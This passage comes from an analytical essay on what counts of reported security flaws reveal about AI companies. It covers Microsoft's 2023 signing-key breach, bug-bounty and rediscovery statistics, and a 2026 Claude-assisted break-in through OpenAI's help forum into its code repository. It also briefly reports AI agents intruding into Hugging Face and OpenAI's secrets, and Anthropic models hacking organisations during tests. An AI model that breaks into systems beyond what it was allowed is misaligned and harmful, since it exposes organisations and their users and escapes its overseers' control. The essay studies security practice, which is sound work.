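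Brockman also has an interest in the argument. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, though he mentions that competitors offer them too. His claim that every company has serious flaws also makes OpenAI's look ordinary. Even if every company does have serious flaws, some may have far more than others or take far longer to fix them.

Brockman's advice also gives outside reports a small part. Most of his ten steps are things a company should do itself, such as reviewing code before release and limiting access. Bug-bounty reports appear once, in a list of old findings that an AI agent could help work through. His argument supports the claim that discoveries are normal, but if attackers will soon search this quickly, a company can't safely wait for outsiders to report its flaws.

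### Microsoft's stolen key

Microsoft is the best evidence for the main objection, that a company can have a busy programme and poor security. Microsoft (2023) reports that it paid $13.8 million to more than 345 researchers in the year to August 2023, and fixed over a thousand potential security problems with their help. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government were reading senior US officials' email on Microsoft's servers.

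The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the hackers entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

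They did it with a stolen signing key. When a user logs in, Microsoft issues a token that lets them into their mailbox, signed with a secret key so that its mail servers can verify it. Anyone with the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. Microsoft created this key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them at all in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old.

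The key should have opened only consumer accounts. But Microsoft had not properly updated the software that checked tokens, so the mail servers also accepted the key for business and government accounts. Together, the stolen key and this flaw gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox on the service.

Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, but the State Department's security staff saw odd activity in the department's mail systems on 15 June. The next day, an alert that the department had written itself produced several warnings. It used detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. By the end of June Microsoft had shut the hackers out, but it lacked the records to establish how or when they had stolen the key. In September it published an explanation that it soon realised was inaccurate. It admitted this to the Board in November and corrected the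 public version the following March, after repeated questions from the Board.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It cited the errors with the key, the uncorrected statement and two other incidents. In 2021, Microsoft let a laptop that the same hackers had already compromised connect to the company network. The other incident was a separate break-in, disclosed in January 2024, by hackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence.

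The Board could compare Microsoft with its competitors, a kind of comparison that is missing for AI companies. It interviewed the major American cloud providers and found that others had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, replaced keys automatically where it could and kept a record of many of the tokens it issued, which made forgeries easier to recognise. Microsoft's failure to do what its competitors were already doing is much stronger evidence of poor security than any count of flaws.

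None of the Board's seven reasons concerned the bug bounty, so its report is not evidence that Microsoft ran the programme badly. But bounty hunters test products from outside, so even a programme that found many other problems would probably have missed that Microsoft had no alarm for old keys and kept too few records to trace a theft.

Microsoft first dealt with the attack itself. By 3 July 2023 it had revoked the key, fixed the software that accepted it, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. That November it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a broader security programme. It also changed its security leadership and, by the time the Board reported, had stopped restricting detailed logs to customers who paid extra. The Board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to go further by publishing a plan with dates for reforming the whole company, and to consider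 delaying new features until security had improved.

In May 2026 Microsoft wrote that it had used the initiative to expand its checking and ranking of flaw reports, and that its own staff and tools had found a larger share of that month's flaws than before. This suggests Microsoft now depends less on outsiders to find its mistakes. However, this is the company's own account, and it is more about product flaws than the neglected keys and missing records that the Board criticised.

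### Bounties in place of security work

Moussouris warns that some companies use bounties to avoid doing security work themselves, which she calls "bug bounty Botox" because it makes a company look good only on the outside. In her conversation with Wittes and colleagues, she said that very small companies were trying to replace their internal security processes with bounties. Other companies fix each reported flaw but never ask why they keep making the same mistake. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounty Botox*, she described a worse practice at a conference in 2022, in which companies pay for reports, use confidentiality terms to keep them secret and leave the flaws unfixed.

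Moussouris had seen this before, around 1999, when she was among the first professional hackers whom companies hired to test their systems. She and her colleagues assumed that the companies would fix the flaws they found, but often the companies did not. She now runs Luta Security, which advises companies on bounties, so she benefits when they decide they need help preparing for one. But she is also criticising a practice she did more than most to spread. She served on the Cyber Safety Review Board, though she took no part in its Microsoft report.

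Defenders of bounties can reply that nobody should use them this way. Moussouris agrees, and says a company should first prevent and find as many flaws as it can, then use a bounty to catch the ones it misses. It should treat each report as a clue to what went wrong in its own processes. This answers the charge that bounties are a bad idea, but it doesn't help an outsider tell whether a particular company uses its bounty as the last layer of protection or the only one, since researchers may send similar reports in either case.

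OpenAI's record here is mixed in ways that a count of reports doesn't show. Its limits on stolen Codex tokens protect users against flaws that nobody has found yet, but its unfinished rollout before the TanStack attack left employees' machines exposed.

A company with good security can still receive recurring reports, so critics who cite only the number of reports have not shown that it is careless. But the reports don't prove that its security is good, either. In August 2023, Microsoft truthfully announced more than a thousand repairs, less than two months after it revoked a key that should have been retired two years earlier.

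## What the number of known flaws says about the number left

Microsoft's customers could have learned more from those thousand repairs if they had known how many flaws there were to begin with and how hard people had searched for them. Critics who cite a long list of flaws as proof of weak security usually don't know these two things either.

### A simple model of searching

Suppose a company's products contain N flaws, all equally hard to find. Searchers find each flaw at a rate r per unit of effort, and they put in T units of effort. The chance that they miss any particular flaw is e^(−rT). On average, they find N(1 − e^(−rT)) flaws and miss N e^(−rT). Discoveries slow down because each extra unit of effort uncovers the same fraction of the flaws that remain.

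An invented company, Alder, has 100 flaws and many people looking for them, so rT is 1. Another, Birch, has 400 flaws but hardly anyone looking, so rT is only 0.1.

| Company | Flaws at the start | rT | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 1 | 63 | 37 |
| Birch | 400 | 0.1 | 38 | 362 |

If both companies fix every reported flaw, Alder has about a tenth as many flaws left as Birch, even though it has had more reports. Anyone who judged them by the public record would wrongly conclude that Birch had fewer left. If rT had been 1 for Birch, its 38 reports would have left only about 22 flaws.

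In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a severe flaw that had been for years in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the web relies on. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016 developers were changing the code three times as often, had made it much less complex, and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The study concludes that the number of known vulnerabilities is not a useful indicator of security. Its evidence that OpenSSL improved is indirect, such as simpler code and a certificate for good development practices, but it would be odd to read the 91 flaws as a sign that OpenSSL had become less safe.

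The model counts a flaw that exposes every user's chats the same as one that exposes a version number. It also assumes that nobody adds new code, that every repair works, and that all flaws are equally hard to find. The last assumption can make an outsider far too optimistic about how many flaws remain.

Another hypothetical company, Cedar, has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Each year, its searchers find 95% of the remaining easy flaws but only 5% of the remaining hard ones. They report about 50 flaws in the first year and about 5 in the second. About 45 flaws then remain, nearly all of them hard, but an analyst who applied the simple model to the two yearly totals would conclude that less than one remained.

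### How far a count should change someone's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying someone's odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds they should accept afterwards.

Suppose that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have weak or strong security, and then learns that it received at least ten serious reports in a year. In this invented example, 60% of weak companies receive that many, as do 50% of strong companies whose products many people search for flaws. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so even odds become 1.2 to 1, and the probability that the company is weak rises from 50% to about 55%. Fewer than ten reports would have lowered it to about 44%, so neither result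 should change the observer's mind much.

Five years of continued reports would raise the probability of weak security to about 71%, but only if each year were independent evidence. In practice, a generous bounty or a famous product can attract researchers every year, regardless of how strong the company's security is.

Ten reports would be stronger evidence of weak security if the observer knew that hardly anyone was searching. Suppose that 20% of weak companies would then receive that many reports, but only 4% of strong ones would. Ten reports would be five times as likely at a weak company as at a strong one, and the probability of weak security would rise to 83%. Critics therefore have a stronger case when a brief search of a company that few people have examined turns up many serious flaws.

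### Whether searching uses flaws up

If searching reduces the number of flaws left in a product, reports should become rarer as the product ages, provided people keep searching equally hard. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for this decline and found little sign of it.

Rescorla used a US government database and kept the programs with the most recorded flaws. This left 1,391 flaws whose age he could estimate. He first looked at single versions of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear fall in the number of flaws discovered as each version aged. He then grouped flaws by the year developers introduced them. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

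Combining all 1,391 flaws did show a decline, but Rescorla warned that this method exaggerated the decline because recently released software hadn't been out long enough to have any old flaws. On that curve, which has the same form as the simple model, searchers found about a fifth of the remaining flaws each year, so half would remain after nearly three years. (Rescorla gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another.) When he repeated the analysis with only the most severe flaws, the decline was slightly slower.

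He concluded that publishing flaws may do more harm than good. Publication helps attackers target everyone who hasn't installed the fix, whereas silence does harm only if an attacker later finds the same flaw. With a 10% chance of that, publishing reduces total damage only if secret use of the flaw would do more than nine times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication.

This argument is somewhat persuasive for coding assistants that people install, but much less so for flaws on an AI company's own servers, which the company can fix before anyone publishes them. Rescorla acknowledged that finding flaws may be worthwhile if a company can fix them without disclosing them.

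In *Milk or Wine*, a 2006 reply, Ozment and Schechter objected that the database didn't reliably record when a flaw had first appeared. They traced each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

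Searching can reduce the number of flaws left, but in OpenBSD it did so slowly. The first half of the old flaws took more than two and a half years to find. OpenBSD was also a favourable case, because Ozment and Schechter chose it for its developers' attention to security.

Ozment and Schechter's work also shows that an estimate of the remaining flaws depends heavily on the choice of model. The simple model, applied to the fall from 58 to 28, gives about 26 old flaws left. But they found that curves of that form didn't fit their data. They tried seven other models, and only one passed their tests. It put the share of old flaws already found at 67.6%, which leaves about 42.

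*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers were not necessarily writing more secure code than their predecessors. The gains therefore seem to come more from fixing old mistakes than from better programming.

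Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching for flaws, as they acknowledge. Reports of OpenBSD's old flaws may have fallen partly because researchers had moved on to newer software. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and found that the number of people fixing flaws rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This doesn't show which caused the other, but it is another reason not to assume that a falling count means fewer flaws remain.

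### Where bounty hunters go

Bug bounties provide more direct evidence that researchers move on. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch, then declined in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a programme that paid for 100 flaws in its first week would pay for about 40 in its tenth and 16 in its hundredth. Under the simple model, a programme with the same fall from 100 to 40 would pay for almost none in its hundredth week.

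The decline seems to have two causes. Each researcher can find only a limited number of flaws in one programme, so further finds get harder. A new programme also opened about every two months, which drew researchers away from older ones even though later finds paid more on average. Maillart and colleagues also found that the number of flaws rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers who joined. A company's reports could therefore fall sharply because a competitor had opened a bounty, even if the company was no safer than before. In some programmes, however, such as Twitter's, discoveries continued at a nearly constant rate.

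Rewards also affect the count. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared the bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 Chrome flaws, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 Firefox flaws. Firefox may have had fewer flaws, but Mozilla also paid about $3,000 per flaw, while Google paid under $1,200. These totals alone don't show whether Chrome had more flaws, more people searching or a lower standard for payment.

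### What duplicate reports can reveal

Two independent searches are enough to estimate the total number of flaws, even without knowing how hard each group searched. Suppose a company's red team finds 40 flaws and its bounty hunters find 30, with 12 flaws on both lists. The red team has found 12 of the bounty hunters' 30 flaws, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the flaws, the total is about 100. In general, the estimate is the sizes of the two lists multiplied together and divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 12. If only 2 flaws appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 600. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch.

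The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small, because a single extra shared flaw, 3 instead of 2, lowers it from 600 to 400. It is also too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the company has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. If the red team finds 35 easy and 5 hard, and the bounty hunters find 26 easy and 4 hard, they would share about 19 flaws, mostly easy ones, and the formula would give a total of about 65 instead of 100. The estimate is too high if the groups look in different places. If the red team studies the login system while the bounty hunters attack the chatbot, they will share few flaws even if the company has few in total.

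Bug bounties regularly produce this kind of evidence, because researchers often report flaws that others have already reported. If most new reports are duplicates, the bounty hunters have probably found most of the flaws they are able to find, though they may have missed many harder ones. If several people independently report a serious flaw, an attacker could easily have found it too. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses how often people rediscover flaws in Chrome and Firefox to estimate how hard those flaws are to discover. It argues that the value of a report depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own staff fixed it.

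Duplicate reports can mislead too. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* warns that researchers talk to each other and often search the same places, so even a casual remark about a product can lead others to look at it. Some bounty hunters share a flaw with friends before reporting it, hoping for a larger total payment. A company that takes months to fix flaws will also receive more duplicates than one that fixes them in days, because people have longer to find each one.

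Outsiders rarely see this evidence. To measure rediscovery in *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) asked more than a dozen software makers and open-source projects for records. They couldn't get them from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco, so they relied mainly on open-source software.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. An earlier version, published in July 2017 and summarised in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, had put the figure at 15% to 20%. A critic pointed out in *something is very wrong with belfer bug* (2017) that a merger of two records in Chrome's database doesn't mean that two people found the flaw. Some of the apparent duplicates came from Google's own automated testing, and others from one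 person reporting the same flaw twice. The researchers checked the duplicates by hand and revised their figures.

In the same year the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a lower estimate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no public fix. They estimated that after a year, other people had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection.

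Earlier studies also found low rates of rediscovery. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) looked for Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder. CERT/CC says that Finifter and colleagues found 15 rediscovered flaws among 668 in Chrome (2.25%), but Herr and colleagues quote the same study's average as 4.6%.

| Study | Flaws examined | Share that others also found |
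|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002 to 2004 | Just under 8% |
| Finifter and colleagues | Chrome | 2.25% or 4.6% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 in Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 in Firefox | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 in Android | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | 57 in OpenSSL | 3.5% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Over 200 secret exploits | 5.7% after a year |

Much of the gap between the two 2017 studies comes from the kinds of flaws they examined. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to the software's makers, including some that may have been hard to exploit. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study examined flaws that skilled specialists had turned into working attacks and kept secret. About 60% of the flaws in the RAND study were in closed-source software, whose code outsiders can't read. The study's sample was also small, with reliable dates for only about 127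 flaws.

The studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a second report to the maker. Such a report is unlikely once a fix is out, because people gain little by reporting a flaw that everyone knows about. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries they recorded came within a month of the first report. Even a famous rediscovery can be missing from the records. Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only the finder at Google in its records. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw only when somebody else made it public, so an attacker who found one and kept quiet would not appear in their figure.

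RAND's 5.7% estimate may be too low, judging by its own data. Ablon and Bogart estimate that exploits last 6.9 years on average, but that about a quarter last no more than 18 months. If that quarter failed at a steady rate, about 17% of all exploits would stop working within a year, which is close to the rates Herr and colleagues found. This is only a rough check, because some exploits may have stopped working for reasons other than rediscovery.

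For AI companies, the most worrying implication is that a busy bounty programme could remove most of the flaws that ordinary criminals would find and still leave many that a state could use. Even at a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, four out of five flaws known to a foreign intelligence service would still be unknown to anyone else a year later. The most severe flaws may also be rediscovered least often. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9% for the highest of five severity levels, but 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two.

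### What changes when AI does the searching

AI tools make it risky to estimate the number of remaining flaws from past reports. Cedar's searchers found 50 flaws in their first year and 5 in their second. If they then started using an AI tool that finds hard flaws ten times as fast, they would report about 18 flaws in the third year instead of about 2, even if Cedar's programmers hadn't written any new code. That would contradict the analyst's view that Cedar had almost no flaws left. Microsoft's record releases in the summer of 2026 fit this pattern.

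It can be hard to tell how long a surge like this will last. The new tool might soon find every flaw it can detect, and reports would then fall again until somebody built a better tool.

AI may also lead separate searches to find more of the same flaws. OpenAI reported that its Codex Security tool had independently found vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that were later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. If those six were a fair sample, the tool had found about two-thirds of the program's flaws. But if the other finders used similar AI tools, the six would be flaws that such tools find easily, and Codex Security would have found a smaller share of the total.

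Attackers can use the same tools, as Herr and colleagues pointed out about fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. If a tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it and find the same flaws as defenders. The rediscovery rates from 2017 reflect human researchers and the fuzzers of the time, so they are probably too low today for flaws that popular AI models can find. If so, each report is more valuable than it used to be, because an attacker would have been more likely to find the flaw soon afterwards, and a high duplicate rate is less reassuring about the flaws that AI tools miss.

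### Products that keep changing

The studies of OpenBSD could detect depletion because at least 61% of the system's code hadn't changed in seven and a half years. AI companies change their products much faster, and new code brings new flaws.

Suppose a company adds 50 flaws a year, and searchers find flaws at a yearly rate of r times the number still unknown. The number of unknown flaws settles at 50/r, where searchers find flaws as fast as the company adds them. The company then receives 50 reports a year whatever r is, but a thorough search (r = 1) leaves 50 unknown flaws and a light one (r = 0.25) leaves 200.

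Suppose the company also keeps replacing old code, which removes some flaws before anyone finds them. If it replaces code at a yearly rate d, the number of unknown flaws settles at 50/(r + d), and searchers report r times that number each year. With d = 0.5, the company replaces about 40% of its code each year.

| Search | Code | Reports a year | Unknown flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Kept | 50 | 50 |
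| Light | Kept | 50 | 200 |
| Thorough | Often replaced | 33 | 33 |
| Light | Often replaced | 17 | 67 |

Critics have a better argument here than they did under the simple model if the company keeps its code. After years of steady searching, a steady number of reports is a fair measure of how fast programmers are adding flaws, though not of how many remain. If the company often replaces its code, the comparison is misleading again, because the thorough search produces twice as many reports and leaves half as many flaws.

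Many AI products are too new for reports to have levelled off. With the light search and code that stays in place, reports would still be rising after four years, at only about 63% of their final level. Alt Security reported the flaws it found in MCP software two years after Anthropic introduced the protocol. In OpenBSD, people took more than two and a half years to report the first half of the old flaws. At that pace, most of the flaws in even the earliest MCP software would still have been unknown when Alt Security reported its findings.

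## Signs that separate weak security from good disclosure

The number of reports rarely separates a careless company from a careful one, because both can receive the same number. An outsider can learn more from a single flaw by asking who found it first, how quickly the company contained and fixed it, whether the same root cause came back, how far an intruder could get with it, whether the company itself noticed the activity, how long the flaw had been there, and how candid the public account is. An answer is useful if its likelihood ratio is far from 1, meaning that it is much more common at weak companies than at strong ones, or the reverse.

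In July 2026 three researchers got into an internal OpenAI code repository, and they later published an almost hour-by-hour account. The case is a good test of the seven signs because they don't all support the same conclusion.

### How three researchers reached OpenAI's code

On 23 July Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron, a security start-up, began examining the public forum where OpenAI's users get help. Another company, Discourse, made the forum's software and hosted the site. Visitors could log in with their OpenAI accounts, and the researchers suspected that whoever controlled the forum could get further into OpenAI.

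Two weaknesses proved the researchers right. The forum processed uploaded pictures with a free image library that lacked a security fix, which let them take control of the forum's server. Because OpenAI's login system trusted the forum too much, they could then take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, including some OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's code on GitHub. The researchers used this to submit a harmless proposed change to the company's main internal repository, as proof that they had got in, and then stopped.

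The researchers had help from Claude, Anthropic's model. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, writes that the version they started with found the weakness in the image library but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released a newer version, Opus 5, and the researchers had a working attack overnight using it.

The three give the following times (in UTC) in their post, which they published under the usernames rootxharsh and colleagues:

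| When | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The researchers start examining how the forum handles pictures |
| 25 July, 05:00 to 06:00 | They take control of the forum's server |
| 25 July, 08:00 to 10:00 | They report the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd |
| 25 July, 13:30 to 15:30 | They enter an employee's account, submit the harmless change, update their report and stop |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side, about 14 hours after the first report |
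| 28 July | Discourse publishes an advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 |
| 13 September | Hacktron publishes its account |

In a comment attached to the payment, OpenAI wrote that its bounty explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". A 2026 report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库*, describes the whole operation as authorised testing, but by OpenAI's account the break-in at the forum was unauthorised.

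Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Hacktron. The company sells security services, and its post invites readers to book a demonstration, so it benefits if the break-in sounds dramatic. But OpenAI confirmed both flaws, and Discourse published an advisory about the one in its software, so the core of the story has other support.

### Negligence or bad luck

Trent (2026) writes in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* that "a competent security program should have treated" the weaknesses "as table stakes". Trent points out that a fix for the image library already existed, that Discourse rated that flaw 8.8 out of 10, and that the login flaw was OpenAI's own. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* presented the break-in as showing how vulnerable frontier labs are.

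Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, was more forgiving. He didn't think OpenAI had been neglecting its security lately, so if this could happen to OpenAI, it could happen to anyone. He said anyone paying $200 a month could use these tools to break into a company like OpenAI. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) relays these comments from TechCrunch.

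Trent's accusation about the image library is weaker than it sounds. The library's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they hadn't labelled the change as a security fix, and the forum's operating system, Debian, didn't include it. Discourse ran the server, so OpenAI couldn't simply have installed the update. The Hacktron researchers later found the same library in software at Slack, Meta and GitHub, and because so many companies shared the weakness, it is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular.

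The charge about the login system is stronger, because Fredrikson's defence doesn't explain why a forum on another company's server could give access to OpenAI staff accounts.

### Who found the flaw first

A company can sort a year's serious flaws by whether its own staff, an outside researcher or an attacker found them. It is a bad sign if attackers found a large share, because a company that searches its own systems and welcomes reports should usually find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI, for example, has an internal model, GPT-Red, that attacks its other models with prompt injections so that the company can make them more resistant before release, according to The Hacker News. 第一财经 reports that OpenAI also temporarily moved about a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work, and that Greg Brockman said this had led the company to find and fix some serious problems.

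Outsiders can rarely tell who first found a flaw. Companies seldom publish what their staff find, and undetected attacks don't appear in the figures, so a flaw credited to a researcher may have been found earlier by an employee or an attacker.

Staff may also know of a weakness that managers leave unfixed. Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about its security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). When OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, some former employees were not surprised. These general concerns are a reason to ask what happens to reports from staff as well as from outsiders, though they don't prove that OpenAI ignored a warning about a particular flaw.

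In the Hacktron case the known finders were outsiders who reported within hours, which is mildly in OpenAI's favour. But they reached the login flaw through a forum that OpenAI had put off limits. That rule would probably have kept an obedient researcher from finding the route, but it wouldn't have stopped a criminal. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had no right to invite attacks on another company's server, and that Discourse accepted reports through its own programme on HackerOne. The exclusion still left a route to staff accounts that OpenAI's invited researchers could not test from end to end.

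### Time to contain and to repair

Containing a flaw means stopping further harm, for example by cancelling stolen tokens, while repairing it means removing the weakness. The time taken to do each should be measured from when the company first learns of the problem. Speed is a good sign because a company can only act quickly if it knows which team owns the faulty system and has somebody available to change it.

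Fixing dangerous flaws quickly may also be getting more important. According to a briefing produced with input from more than 250 security leaders, companies can no longer just find flaws, but must also decide which ones are dangerous and fix those before somebody turns them into working attacks (Fortune, 2026).

A company's average repair time can be low even when some serious flaws stay open for months. Suppose a company receives ten serious reports, fixes eight of them in five days each and leaves two open all year. Its average repair time is five days, because the average excludes unfinished repairs. The share of reports still open after 30 days, here 20%, is harder to make look good. The security company Tenable published seven ChatGPT flaws and attack techniques in November 2025, and OpenAI had dealt with only some of them, according to The Hacker News. An average repair time would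 leave out the others.

A fix in about 14 hours is fast, especially since 25 July was a Saturday. OpenAI had taken 13 days to fix the Codex start-up flaw, although that fix had to go into a tool that people install. Yicai (第一财经) adds that OpenAI limited what the forum's login tokens could do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, so it contained the problem as well as fixing it. Discourse had a fix ready on 27 July according to Hacktron, or on 25 July according to Yicai.

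Two details make OpenAI's time a little less impressive. The researchers entered the employee's account between 3.5 and 7.5 hours after their first report, so the route was still open after OpenAI had been warned. They also messaged friends at OpenAI directly, which may have got them a faster response than a researcher without friends there would have had.

### Whether the same root cause returns

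The best-known evidence on this sign comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software and lists zero-days that attackers have exploited. In *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (2022), Maddie Stone, a researcher on the team, reviewed the 18 zero-days listed for the first half of that year and found that at least nine were variants of flaws that the software's makers had already fixed.

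Stone found two ways this happened. Some makers had blocked the route described in the original report but left the underlying mistake in place, so attackers reached it by another route. In other cases the original fix worked, but a later change to the code undid it.

The newer figure, for all of 2022, is somewhat lower. In *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), Stone counted 17 variants among 41 exploited flaws, or 41%. In 2020 it was six of 24, or 25%. These numbers cover browsers, phones and operating systems, and predate the AI tools that now make it easier to search for variants.

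The 41% is a share of attacks. The share of fixes that fail must be far smaller, because software makers fixed thousands of flaws in 2022. To judge one company, an outsider would want to know how many of its fixes were followed by another report with the same cause within, say, a year. Even that number could mislead, because attackers and researchers favour variants when a published fix shows them where to look. A group of related flaws soon after a fix can be a good sign if the company's own staff found them, since CISA recommends searching for such flaws.

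The result also depends on how broadly someone defines the root cause. If the root cause was OpenAI's excess trust in the forum, the repair looks sound, because narrowing the forum's tokens should also stop attackers who take over the forum in some other way. But the shared-link flaw that Parameter reported three months later also involved an outside component. Although the code and the attack were different, in both cases OpenAI had not kept a component it didn't write separate enough from people's accounts.

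If that counts as one root cause, it returned within three months. This broad definition is useful to OpenAI's engineers, who could look for other components in the same position. It is less useful for comparing companies, because almost every large website depends on outside code and could fail in the same general way.

### How far one flaw reaches

Careful companies assume they will miss some flaws, and they limit how much an intruder could reach through each one. To measure this, someone starts from a single flaw or stolen account and lists what an intruder could read or change and how many people would be affected.

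OpenAI's internal code was in a monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub sets read access for a whole repository, so an account that can read one project in a monorepo can read the others. A company can require colleagues to approve each change, but this doesn't limit what the account can read. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told Plumb that such a repository can become a "monolithic target".

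Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, said that monorepos concentrate risk, though they aren't dangerous in themselves. Coding agents increase that risk because they can search a large body of code much faster than a human intruder. He advises companies to give agents their own identities, with short-lived keys and the narrowest permissions possible. In the Hacktron case, the agent used an employee's access, so whoever controlled the employee's account also controlled what the agent could reach.

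The strongest evidence against OpenAI in this case is how far the flaw reached. It was in a help forum, but it gave access to staff accounts and then to the company's main code repository. It also exposed other people who had logged in to the forum, along with any email, Slack or GitHub accounts they had connected.

The damage had limits. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Yicai that the repository contains much of the code behind its algorithms but no model weights. The researchers only proposed a change, and nobody has shown that OpenAI would have accepted a malicious one.

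Outsiders can't easily measure how far an attacker could get, because responsible researchers stop early. Hacktron's estimate that it could "theoretically" have reached a huge range of services is plausible, but the researchers rightly didn't test it. Accounts differ on what they read. Plumb reports that they stopped before reading source code, while 第一财经 reports that OpenAI's review found limited reading of code and of information about private repositories. Both could be true if Codex opened some files to prepare the change and the researchers never looked at them.

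OpenAI had a second deep intrusion in the same month. While its agents were breaking into Hugging Face, they also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The secrets included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents were unusually capable intruders, but two unrelated routes deep into the same company in one month are still more worrying than either alone.

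### Whether the company noticed the activity itself

One sign is how soon after an intruder's first action the company itself noticed, if it noticed at all. A company that notices quickly can limit the harm from flaws that nobody has reported. Microsoft failed badly in 2023, when an intruder used a stolen key and a customer noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

An alert shouldn't count as a sign of good security unless someone acts on it. Axios reports that OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI would have passed a test based only on whether its monitoring tools had raised an alert.

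Failing to notice an intrusion may also be too common to identify weak companies reliably. After Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, two of the three said they had not previously detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, and three is a tiny sample. But if many ordinary organisations miss intruders, an AI company that misses one may be no worse than average, even though it has more to protect.

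A company can get a better measure by hiring a red team to break in without warning its security staff, then recording how many intrusions the staff catch and how quickly.

In the Hacktron case, there is no public information on whether OpenAI noticed anything before the report arrived. OpenAI reviewed its GitHub access afterwards, so it evidently kept some useful records. By the time the researchers entered the employee's account, OpenAI already had their first report and a reason to look, so an alarm at that point would be less impressive than an earlier one. Failing to detect the access would not be strong evidence of poor monitoring either, because one harmless change from a real employee's account is hard to tell from normal work.

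### How long the flaw had been there

Anyone can work out the age of a flaw in published code from the version history, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, but usually only the company knows the age of a flaw on its own servers.

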